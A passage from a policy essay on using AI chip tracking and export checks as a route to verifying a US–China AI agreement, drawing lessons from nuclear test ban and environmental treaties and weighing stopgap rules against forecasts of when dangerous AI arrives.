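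Tracking supports a response by giving officials early warning. The March text would require a report to BIS whenever a check could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or there was evidence of tampering. Officials could then investigate and perhaps prosecute, but they could not disable the chip, and prosecution would be of little use if the owner were a foreign government.

### What an agreement would have to add

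Export officials mainly need to know whether a chip is outside China, while an inspector under an AI agreement would need to know whether it is in a particular declared building. Delay-based checks are much less useful for the inspector's purpose. One kilometre adds only 0.01 milliseconds to a round trip in fibre, and small variations in the network or in the chip's signing time would easily hide that. Verifiers could put a landmark inside each data centre, but somebody trusted by both sides would have to install it and protect it from tampering, so the check would again depend on a form of physical access.

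The secret keys are also hard for rivals to trust. US officials can reasonably trust the keys in Nvidia's chips because they trust Nvidia. Chinese verifiers checking an American data centre would have to consider that Nvidia might have kept copies, which would let a computer elsewhere respond in place of chips that had been moved. Americans would have the same worry about Huawei. China has already cited US tracking proposals when accusing Nvidia's chips of having back doors, so it is unlikely to simply accept the American system. The two sides could witness the creation of the keys together, or use separate monitoring devices that both can take apart.

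Both sides would also have to accept checks at home. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and Nvidia's requirement covers companies outside the United States. Neither gives a foreign inspector any information about an American developer's data centre. China would have little reason to accept tracking on those terms, except perhaps as a condition of buying chips.

An agreement would still need a way to check the work done on the chips. Compute provisioning audits are a plausible start, since they already count FLOP, but they depend on the cloud company's own records. A developer that owns its data centre has no separate provider to audit. Verifiers would need the chip logs and sample reruns used in compute accounting, and none of the export checks in use or before Congress would provide them.

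Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This would strengthen the response to violations, because officials might be able to refuse a licence to a diverted chip, making it far less useful. It could also help with undeclared chips, since new chips from the companies covered would be of little use to anyone who kept them off the register. The degree of control would depend on details such as how often a licence had to be renewed. Monthly renewal would affect a chip stolen after installation, but a single check at first use would not.

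The plan would not cover older chips or Chinese ones, and a licence to operate need not reveal what a chip computes. China might also find licensing harder to accept than a location check, because a location check tells an American agency where a chip is, while licensing could let the agency decide whether the chip runs. Belfield's third phase has the same problem, since it might include a remote switch-off. A joint body could in principle issue the licences, but neither government has proposed giving up that much control over its own chips.

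### Signs of growth or stalling

The final text of the NDAA will be the earliest evidence of whether chip tracking is developing into verification. A compulsory register would be the clearest sign that it is, even if the deadlines stayed long, because every later check depends on knowing which chips to look for. If the bill passes with the register still optional, the next sign will be whether the Commerce Department creates one anyway and whether it requires signals from the chips or accepts sworn statements. Dropping the bill in favour of Nvidia's own programme would suggest that progress towards verification is stalling.

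Nvidia could show progress by publishing the share of its exported chips that the tool covers. BIS could do so by publishing how many chips it asked about, how many it could locate and how it followed up on the rest. A check that exposed an unsuspected diversion would be even more encouraging. Enrolling several million chips would mean much less if BIS never asked for the data. It would also matter whether AMD and other chipmakers adopted compatible checks, since inspectors could hardly run a separate system for every brand.

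The decisive steps toward verifying an AI agreement would go beyond exports. An American developer could let outside verifiers test location checks and workload logs in one of its data centres, and US and Chinese engineers could jointly design a monitoring device and then try to break it. Tracking will have stalled as a route to verification if, by the early 2030s, it covers nearly every exported chip but no data centre in the United States, and China has moved most of its AI work to chips outside the system.

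## What partial arms control and environmental agreements led to

The first US chip controls date from 2022, so they are too recent to show what a partial measure becomes over twenty or thirty years. Treaties on weapons and pollution have a longer record. Governments have often signed a limited agreement and promised a fuller one later. Some kept the promise within a few years, and others still haven't.

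### Agreements that grew

Nuclear safeguards began much as chip tracking has, with a supplier checking up on its customers. From 1955 the United States provided research reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements that let its officials inspect only what it had supplied. In the 1960s, starting with Japan, it handed many of these inspections over to the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, then required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light, the agency's board in 1997 approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it.

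An exporter's checks grew into an international inspectorate over about forty years. But the treaty never required the five recognised nuclear powers to open their facilities to inspectors, and they have voluntarily accepted only limited inspections. A chip inspectorate that developed the same way would cover countries that import advanced chips but not American developers.

Seismologists built a system for monitoring a nuclear test ban before there was a treaty that needed it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground nuclear tests by sharing seismic data. The group ran trials of an international network in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. For most of the 1980s governments were not negotiating a full test ban. When they did negotiate one, between 1994 and 1996, they drew heavily on the group's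 work for the treaty's monitoring system.

That treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network operates and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification but would support the monitoring system.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to share research on the ozone layer but set no limits on chemicals. Members could not agree on controls for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were suspected of destroying ozone, so they arranged to keep negotiating. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone above Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the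 end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that stay outside it, much as Belfield would restrict sales of chips. The convention gave governments a forum for negotiation, but the Antarctic discovery and the prospect of affordable substitutes probably did more to produce the limits.

### Agreements that stalled

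The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). According to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy settled for a partial ban because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) did not open for signature until 1996, and the United States has signed but not ratified it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

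Fallout from nuclear tests had frightened the public. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved tests underground, which removed most of the fallout and may well have weakened the pressure for a full ban. But the treaty did not displace a full ban at the time, because the Soviet position on inspections made one unattainable in 1963. If the treaty crowded out a full ban, it did so later, by making continued testing easier to tolerate.

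The bans on biological and chemical weapons come close to a natural experiment. Diplomats had long discussed the two together but separated them around 1970. Governments quickly agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and expanded a secret weapons programme anyway. Governments later spent six years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no such protocol. Governments did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993, but it created an inspectorate that has since overseen the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents.

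The comparison between the biological and chemical weapons treaties only weakly favours waiting for a verifiable treaty, partly because a chemical weapons ban is easier to verify. Militarily useful quantities of chemical weapons require industrial plants and large stockpiles, which inspectors can find and count. A state can hide a biological programme in ordinary laboratories and regrow its stocks from a small sample. In this respect, a very large training run resembles a chemical plant, and fine-tuning an existing model resembles work in a biological laboratory. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also committed its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, so it may have helped to bring about the stronger treaty.

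### The Threshold Test Ban

The closest historical parallel to a compute threshold is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. Negotiators agreed on its text within weeks. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation in Moscow, counts five weeks of talks. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007), who negotiated for the Soviet side, recalls about three.

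Soviet weapons officials first wanted a quota that allowed one or two nuclear tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. Timerbaev recalls that the Americans would not discuss it and that it would have required stricter monitoring than the Soviets would accept. The delegations therefore agreed on a single yield limit and left the number to be decided at the summit.

Accounts differ on how the leaders chose the 150-kiloton limit. A former American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, and that Henry Kissinger brought the figure down to 200 and then 150. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the American arms control agency had recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100, and Kissinger raised it to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. In both accounts, weapons programmes and summit bargaining determined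 the limit. Van der Vink and Paine add that foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons.

The limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976, to leave time for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers hoped to use these explosions for work such as digging canals. In the meantime, both countries could test warheads with much higher yields. The director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, testified in 1987 that tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify the yields of warheads for two new missiles.

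### Why the yields were so hard to agree on

Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but estimating its size was harder. Seismologists measured the waves and converted the result into a yield with a formula of this form:

seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

They had worked out A and B from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. Rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the signal also travels well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

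The negotiators knew about this problem. The treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct area, which would have helped each side work out the correction. But the exchange depended on both countries ratifying the treaty, and the United States did not. Some senators held back because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and without ratification they could not get the data that could have reassured them. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

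Both governments nonetheless promised in 1976 to observe the limit. By 1985 the United States had sent 13 inquiries about possible breaches and received eight, according to a document that Timerbaev kept. From 1981 to 1990 the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. An American scientific panel had accepted in 1977 that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction for the test site, but it chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that neglect of geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine report that the estimates for all Soviet tests fell within the range expected from measurement error if every test had obeyed the limit, but Ifft writes that no outsider knows whether the Soviet Union ever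 exceeded it.

Officials also disagreed about what the uncertainty meant. They described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* gives the sceptics' view that this made the treaty practically unverifiable. But a country that cheated could not control the direction of the error. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the chance of two such tests both doing so was about 1 in 1,600 if the errors were independent. A country testing exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it about half the time. Repeated measurements would expose persistent cheating, but they would not correct a mistaken allowance for the test site, which pushes every estimate in the same direction.

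The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this margin good enough because they thought a breach small or rare enough to escape notice would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration looked at similar measurements and called for a renegotiation. Better seismology alone could not have settled the disagreement, because the administrations applied different standards of adequate verification.

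### Joint measurement and its results

The threshold treaty had few supporters in the United States. Ifft recalls that advocates of testing feared it would lead to a full ban, while arms control groups feared it would delay one. President Carter set it aside to pursue a full ban directly. Van der Vink and Paine explain that supporters of a full ban also feared that opponents would attach crippling conditions to ratification. Reagan, who opposed a full ban, insisted on repairing the threshold treaty first.

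American and Soviet scientists began cooperating before their governments had settled anything. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The next year, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help break the diplomats' deadlock. They decided that each side would measure one of the other's explosions on site. The measurements took place in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September.

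The Americans favoured a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the yield. A one-metre error in measuring that distance could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have made the American test a violation. The Soviet news agency said that distant seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, showed 140 kilotons, within the legal limit. The physicist who led the Soviet team later put the yield at 180. CORRTEX's declared margin of about 30 per cent was wide enough to cover all of these figures.

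Both governments were satisfied anyway. New protocols in June 1990 let each side measure any of the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site and gather data from seismic stations in the other's territory. The Senate consented unanimously that September, but few tests were left to monitor. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, so American teams never monitored one under it.

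Van der Vink and Paine consider the whole dispute a detour that successfully delayed a full ban. Their best evidence is a 1988 article by Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a ban who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon. He reported that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The technique works only on an announced explosion at a known place, so the time governments spent on it did not help them detect secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine plainly wanted a full ban, and Paine worked for the NRDC, but Gaffney had no reason to help their case.

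Still, the threshold treaty probably delayed a full ban only slightly in the 1980s. It gave the American government a respectable first step to insist on, but that government opposed a full ban and would have found other grounds for delay. The treaty probably helped a little in the 1990s, when the government wanted a full ban. Timerbaev says that negotiators reused some elements of the treaty's verification system in the CTBT, and officials on both sides had grown used to having foreigners at their test sites.

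### Kilotons and FLOP

A kiloton limit and a compute threshold both use a number as a proxy for something harder to measure, the first for a test's value to weapons designers and the second for a model's capability. Both proxies have weakened. High-yield tests mattered less by the 1980s because missiles were more accurate and designers had become better at extrapolating from small tests. Reasoning at run time has weakened the link between training compute and capability.

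Outside estimates of either number depend on a conversion that varies from site to site. Suppose that inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and assume 40 per cent utilisation, when its engineers achieve 60. They would estimate a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at only 0.8 × 10^26, and would repeat the mistake on every run at that site. Calibration on work of known size would correct the error, but the threshold treaty postponed that step until ratification. Parties to an AI agreement could begin exchanging calibration data when they sign.

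Combining methods also helps. If n independent methods are each accurate to within a factor K, van der Vink and Paine give the combined accuracy as:

combined factor = K^(1/√n)

Combining three estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of two, with independent errors, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Inspectors could try this with power records, chip logs and network traffic, though the errors would not be fully independent if all three estimates relied on the same assumption about chip efficiency.

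The treaty's drafters also allowed for mistakes. Under an understanding submitted to the Senate, known as the "whoops" clause, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although the other side could ask for consultations. An agreement on training compute would need a similar clause, because engineers can misjudge how much compute a run will use, and treating each small overshoot as cheating invites the kind of accusations that damaged the threshold treaty.

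Nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test by its effects, so under the companion treaty, negotiators classified explosions by location instead of intent. Any explosion at a declared weapons site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. AI negotiators could similarly require all large training runs to take place at registered sites, and apply the limit to every run there whatever its stated purpose. That way, inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was for medicine or for hacking. Timerbaev admits that the nuclear rule did not stop a country from disguising a weapons test as a peaceful explosion.

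The comparison with nuclear test bans fails at detection. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides verification into detecting an event, identifying it as a nuclear explosion and estimating its yield, and calls the first two steps easy at 150 kilotons. For AI, those two steps may be the hardest, because a training run sends out no shock wave, it can look like other computing, and a developer can pause it or spread it over several sites. CORRTEX shows the danger of concentrating on measurement, since even a perfect method of measuring declared training runs would not find undeclared ones.

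Inside a declared site, however, an inspector might measure training compute more accurately than anyone measured the yield of a nuclear bomb. Even a bomb's builders could not predict or measure its yield precisely, whereas a developer can keep accurate records of the work its chips do. The inspector would need access to those records and a way to check them.

### Do shallow agreements deepen?

Individual treaties can support either side, so political scientists have looked for a general pattern. Some advise governments to begin with an agreement that has no penalties, because penalties discourage countries from joining and make members more adversarial. They expect members to learn from one another and gradually accept stricter commitments. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls supporters of this approach transformationalists. Their argument resembles policy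 sequencing, with countries in place of domestic interest groups.

Downs used data from 21 environmental agreements and concluded that starting with a partial agreement does not reliably move countries to ever deeper cooperation. Enforcement also seemed to be less of an obstacle to expanding an agreement than critics of this approach claim. In his case examples, changes in relative prices appeared to explain progress better than discussion among members did, which fits the role of CFC substitutes in the Montreal Protocol. Downs, Danish and Barsoom returned to the subject in a 2000 article subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?"

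He also compared how much an agreement requires countries to change, which he calls its depth, with how much enforcement it provides for. In a set of environmental agreements the correlation was 0.74, so one statistically accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. This suggests that an agreement without enforcement will seldom require much change. It does not prove that enforcement makes depth possible, because countries may simply add penalties once they have decided to accept serious commitments.

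In a coordination game, such as agreeing on how to notify one another of nuclear accidents, no country gains by breaking the rule once the others follow it. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, all countries do better if all cooperate, but each does better still if it alone cheats. Downs points out that young agreements often consist of principles and forums that nobody has much reason to violate. Good compliance at that stage is therefore weak evidence of how countries will behave once the agreement restricts something valuable. A shared format for reporting training runs is mostly a coordination problem, whereas a cap on the runs is much closer to a Prisoners' Dilemma.

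The Mediterranean's environmental plan is an example of a shallow start that went badly. According to an earlier study by Downs and two colleagues, quoted in Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, the plan won consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased.

These findings apply only partly to an agreement between the United States and China. Environmental treaties usually have many members, and Downs expects each country's incentive to punish a violator to fall as membership grows. Two rivals can retaliate directly. But he warns that simple retaliation runs into difficulty when countries are unsure whether a violation occurred, as happened with the Soviet yields.

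### What separates growth from stalling

Four conditions could explain why some agreements went further than others: technical work that continued without a treaty, a standing body, a shock, and rivals willing to accept checks.

| First step | Technical work | Standing body | Shock | Willing rivals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bilateral safeguards, from 1955 | Yes | IAEA, from 1957 | Iraq's programme, 1991 | Yes, with their own sites largely exempt | Wider inspections after 1970 and 1997 |
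| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes, especially from 1976 | None of its own | None comparable | Briefly, in the 1990s | CTBT in 1996, not in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little before the 1990s | Only a small support office, from 2006 | Exposure of the Soviet programme | No | No verification |
| Chemical weapons, left for later | Yes | Negotiating forum only | Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s | Yes, by about 1990 | Inspected treaty in 1993 |
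| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Yes | None | None comparable | Yes, from the late 1980s | New protocol and entry into force in 1990 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Yes | UN Environment Programme | Antarctic ozone loss, 1985 | Yes, by 1987 | CFC limits in 1987 |

A shock alone is not enough to produce stronger verification. Russia's president acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme had more effect, partly because the IAEA already had a board that could approve new powers and staff who could use them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had no comparable body, so a technical dispute over how rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan affected seismic estimates of explosive yield became a political fight in Washington.

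Technical work cannot make governments willing to agree, but it can help them reach an agreement sooner once they are. Governments negotiated the CTBT in under three years, with two seismic trials complete and a third under way. This is the best historical argument for testing AI verification methods now, even for someone who expects no agreement soon.

The rivals' willingness is the explanation that best fits the outcomes, but it is nearly circular if the only evidence of willingness is that they signed. How they behaved before signing is better evidence. The Soviet Union let American scientists place seismometers near its main test site four years before the new protocol. An equivalent today would be a Chinese or American developer letting foreign engineers take power readings during a training run of known size. The two governments' agreement to hold talks on AI is a much weaker sign of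 willingness.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the sample. Several of the cases also involve the same two superpowers, and much of the progress came between 1990 and 1997, when the end of the Cold War could have produced it even without the earlier agreements. The sample is also selective, because historians tend to remember treaties that succeeded or failed dramatically better than those that changed nothing.

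### How chips differ from warheads

Governments own all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Private companies own most of the about 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, and they rent them out, resell them and replace them every few years. A limit on nuclear tests took some military advantage from two governments, whereas a limit on training would also take revenue from some of the world's richest companies. The lost revenue would add domestic opponents and, in Downs's terms, increase the gain from cheating for any country that let its own companies keep training. Companies are also harder to bind than a weapons laboratory, because they can move work and staff abroad.

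Chips are easier to regulate in some respects. They have ordinary uses, so a company can accept a chip register and keep its hardware. Nearly all advanced chips also come from a few factories.

The old treaties also offer an example of how to protect secrets during inspections. The companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions let foreign observers attend the largest blasts but denied them access to the explosive device and to any information about its construction. AI inspectors would likewise need to confirm how much computing a developer had done without seeing a model's weights. A leak would be more serious with AI, because someone who copied the weights could run the model, while a glimpse of a bomb might reveal part of its design.

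## How the time available changes the answer

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to get from signature to entry into force. A delay that long is acceptable only if the danger a government wants to control is at least as far off. So two people may agree about the politics of a stopgap rule, including that it will make a verification regime less likely, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. If one of them expects dangerous AI systems in 2028, she may think there is no time for a regime anyway and accept whatever the stopgap offers. If the other expects them in 2045, he has much more to lose from the stopgap, because a regime could still take effect in time.

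### A sum for the net benefit

Call the date when dangerous systems arrive the horizon, and assume that rules adopted after it come too late. The net benefit of a stopgap is then roughly:

net benefit = s × d + (p1 − p0) × S × m

The stopgap cuts risk by s each year and stays in force for d years. A durable regime would cut risk by S each year and operate for m years before the horizon. As before, p1 is the chance of getting that regime with the stopgap, and p0 is the chance without it.

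Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stopgap cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year and the regime would cut it by 1 point a year. Suppose also that the stopgap either raises or lowers the chance of the regime by 10 percentage points.

| Stopgap lasts | Regime could operate for | Net benefit if the stopgap makes the regime less likely | Net benefit if it makes the regime more likely |
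|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | +0.5 points | +1.5 points |
| 15 months | 5 years | −0.25 points | +0.75 points |
| 15 months | No time | +0.25 points | +0.25 points |

A stopgap that lasts five years is worth having even if it crowds the regime out, because 0.2 × 5 − 0.10 × 1 × 5 = +0.5. If a new government repeals it after 15 months, about as long as Biden's executive order lasted, the direct benefit falls to 0.25 points. That is less than the 0.5 points lost to crowding out, so the rule does net harm. But if the horizon is three years away and nobody could have a regime ready by then, m is 0. The repealed stopgap then has a net benefit of 0.25 points regardless of its effect on later politics, so the dispute between Belfield and Leicht doesn't affect the decision.

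A repealed stopgap that crowds out the regime is a net loss if the regime could operate for more than 2.5 years. Someone unsure of the horizon can use the average value of m, the number of years the regime could operate. If m is equally likely to be 0 or 5, its average is 2.5, so the stopgap nets zero on average.

The sum is crude. It gives every year before the horizon equal weight, but the last few are probably the most dangerous because models will be most capable then. A rule repealed early may therefore cover only the safest years. The sum also leaves out money, the benefits people lose if useful AI arrives later, and the chance that officials abuse their new powers. Finally, it treats the horizon as fixed, but a regime that halted development would push it back.

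The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a stopgap brings the regime forward without making it more likely. If the regime has a 30 per cent chance either way, but inspectors can start a year sooner because a chip register already exists, the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 points, which is more than the repealed rule achieves directly.

### How long verification takes to build

Published estimates of how long verification methods would take to prepare range from no time to about eight years, depending mostly on how much new hardware a method needs. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could also start quickly.

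Scher and Thiergart estimate that limits on the connections between chips would take under two years. Engineers would group chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and a link of about 1 megabit per second to anything outside. The slow link can carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but it is too slow for the updates that pods must exchange to train a large model together. The limit is meant to slow such training about a hundredfold, even if developers cut this traffic to a ten-thousandth of its usual volume. Loading a large model through the slow link would take some 75 days, so operators would need a switch, watched by inspectors or cameras, that opens a faster connection every couple of days.

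Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor attached to existing chips would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five, including the time to replace the old stock. On-chip metering would take the longest, at five and a half to eight years according to figures Ansari cites.

Harack and colleagues assess whole agreements instead of single devices. They conclude that inspectors could not verify rules about data-centre computations if governments adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort.

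The closest thing to an emergency timetable comes from Plan A, a proposal for a US–China agreement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a secondhand summary, says the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Manufacturing and installing the equipment would take additional time.

These estimates are less independent than they look. Aaron Scher co-authored the Harack report, as did Onni Aarne, whose work supplied Ansari's figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people work on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic count. Much of their work is still at the design stage. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks, but gives only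 a schematic design.

Because so few people work on this research, more money could speed it up considerably. IFP wants government and industry to share test hardware, and estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. Money would speed up deployment less, because data-centre owners would still have to modify or replace millions of chips.

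Politics could add further delay. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may hold up verification before technical limits do.

### When dangerous systems might arrive

IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI to take over AI research fully by 2028. It also cites a simple model from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, argues in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

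The forecasts concern different events. Automated research is most dangerous if it makes AI improve much faster, and the evidence on that is mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress. Company leaders also have a commercial interest in predicting early dates, and METR's model extrapolates trends that could slow. Winter and Bullock claim only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, which is consistent with much later dates.

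The table shows how many years each method could operate before each of four possible horizons, if work began in January 2027 and each horizon fell at the end of its year. The 2045 horizon is an invented date, included for readers who think the published forecasts are far too early.

| Method and lead time | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections, at once if governments allow access | 2 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
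| Plan A's technology, 1–2 years to develop | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 17–18 |
| Secure processors added to existing chips, 1–3 years | 0–1 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 16–18 |
| New secure chips, 2–5 years | 0 | 0–2 | 1–4 | 14–17 |
| Verifiable rules on data-centre computations, 5 years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| On-chip metering, 5.5–8 years | 0 | 0 | 0–0.5 | 11–13.5 |

All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that governments reach agreement by the time the technology is ready.

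With a 2028 horizon, only inspections could be ready more than a year before the deadline, and governments would have to admit the inspectors almost immediately. With a 2030 horizon, processors added to existing chips would leave one to three years. That range includes the example's 2.5-year tipping point, so a modest disagreement about engineering could change whether a stopgap that the next president will probably repeal is worth adopting. With a 2032 horizon, the same processors would leave at least three years, and the harm from crowding out would exceed the short-lived rule's benefit. With a 2045 horizon, every method would leave more than a decade, so the rule's effect on later politics would outweigh almost anything it could do directly.

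Governments may need to start early even if they expect the danger to come late. Plan A reportedly assumes it would take about ten years for somebody to assemble computing power that nobody can track. Ansari warns that chip-making may not stay concentrated in a few firms for much longer than the hardware takes to develop. Even someone who expects danger in 2045 has a reason to want a chip register soon, since inspectors would struggle to reconstruct twenty years of sales.

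### How long an agreement could hold

A regime might also break down before the horizon. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it restarts two years later, with far more chips, it needs under six. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so both sides need more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause.

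In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the pause never makes sense. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. The numbers depend on assumed national payoffs and on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so they are not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. By the same logic, an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

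Gan's result suggests that a stopgap could also help by making monitoring cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring adds 12.9 months, or about 1.1 years, to m. If the regime has a 30 per cent chance of coming about and cuts risk by 1 point a year, the extra time reduces expected risk by about 0.3 points, again slightly more than the repealed stopgap's direct benefit. Export enforcement that made location checks cheap and routine could help lower monitoring costs even if it did nothing to persuade governments to sign.

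### Asking for the full regime at once

Having little time can also be a reason to skip the stopgap. If governments have time for only one serious effort, they could use it to build a regime strong enough to stop the danger, such as the halt led by the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose.

The calculation gives this argument some support if the time available isn't fixed. The agreement in *AI 2040* delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so a successful halt creates much of the time in which it operates. If each extra year is worth 1 point, the ten-year delay is worth 10 points, and a campaign that raised the chance of such a halt by only 3 percentage points would be worth 0.3 points. Immature technology need not rule out a halt if governments give inspectors enough access.

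The 3 percentage points are the weak point, because a nearer danger makes a treaty more urgent but may not make governments readier to sign one, and an early treaty would require more of them. IFP expects that a reliable international deal today would require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Even in Plan A, according to Gan, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race but pause only in 2035.

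A crisis could change governments' minds much faster. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. But the Partial Test Ban, which followed the missile crisis within a year, had no on-site inspections. An AI agreement made quickly would probably also be limited to what governments could already check.

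I think a short horizon strengthens the case for stopgaps that inspectors could use immediately, such as a chip register, a list of large data centres and protected channels for whistleblowers. These would reduce the guesswork in a crude early regime, and campaigners could ask for them while still arguing for a treaty. A reporting threshold that nobody checks would help much less. The export checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe would take about a year to introduce, which is soon enough to matter even if the horizon is 2028.
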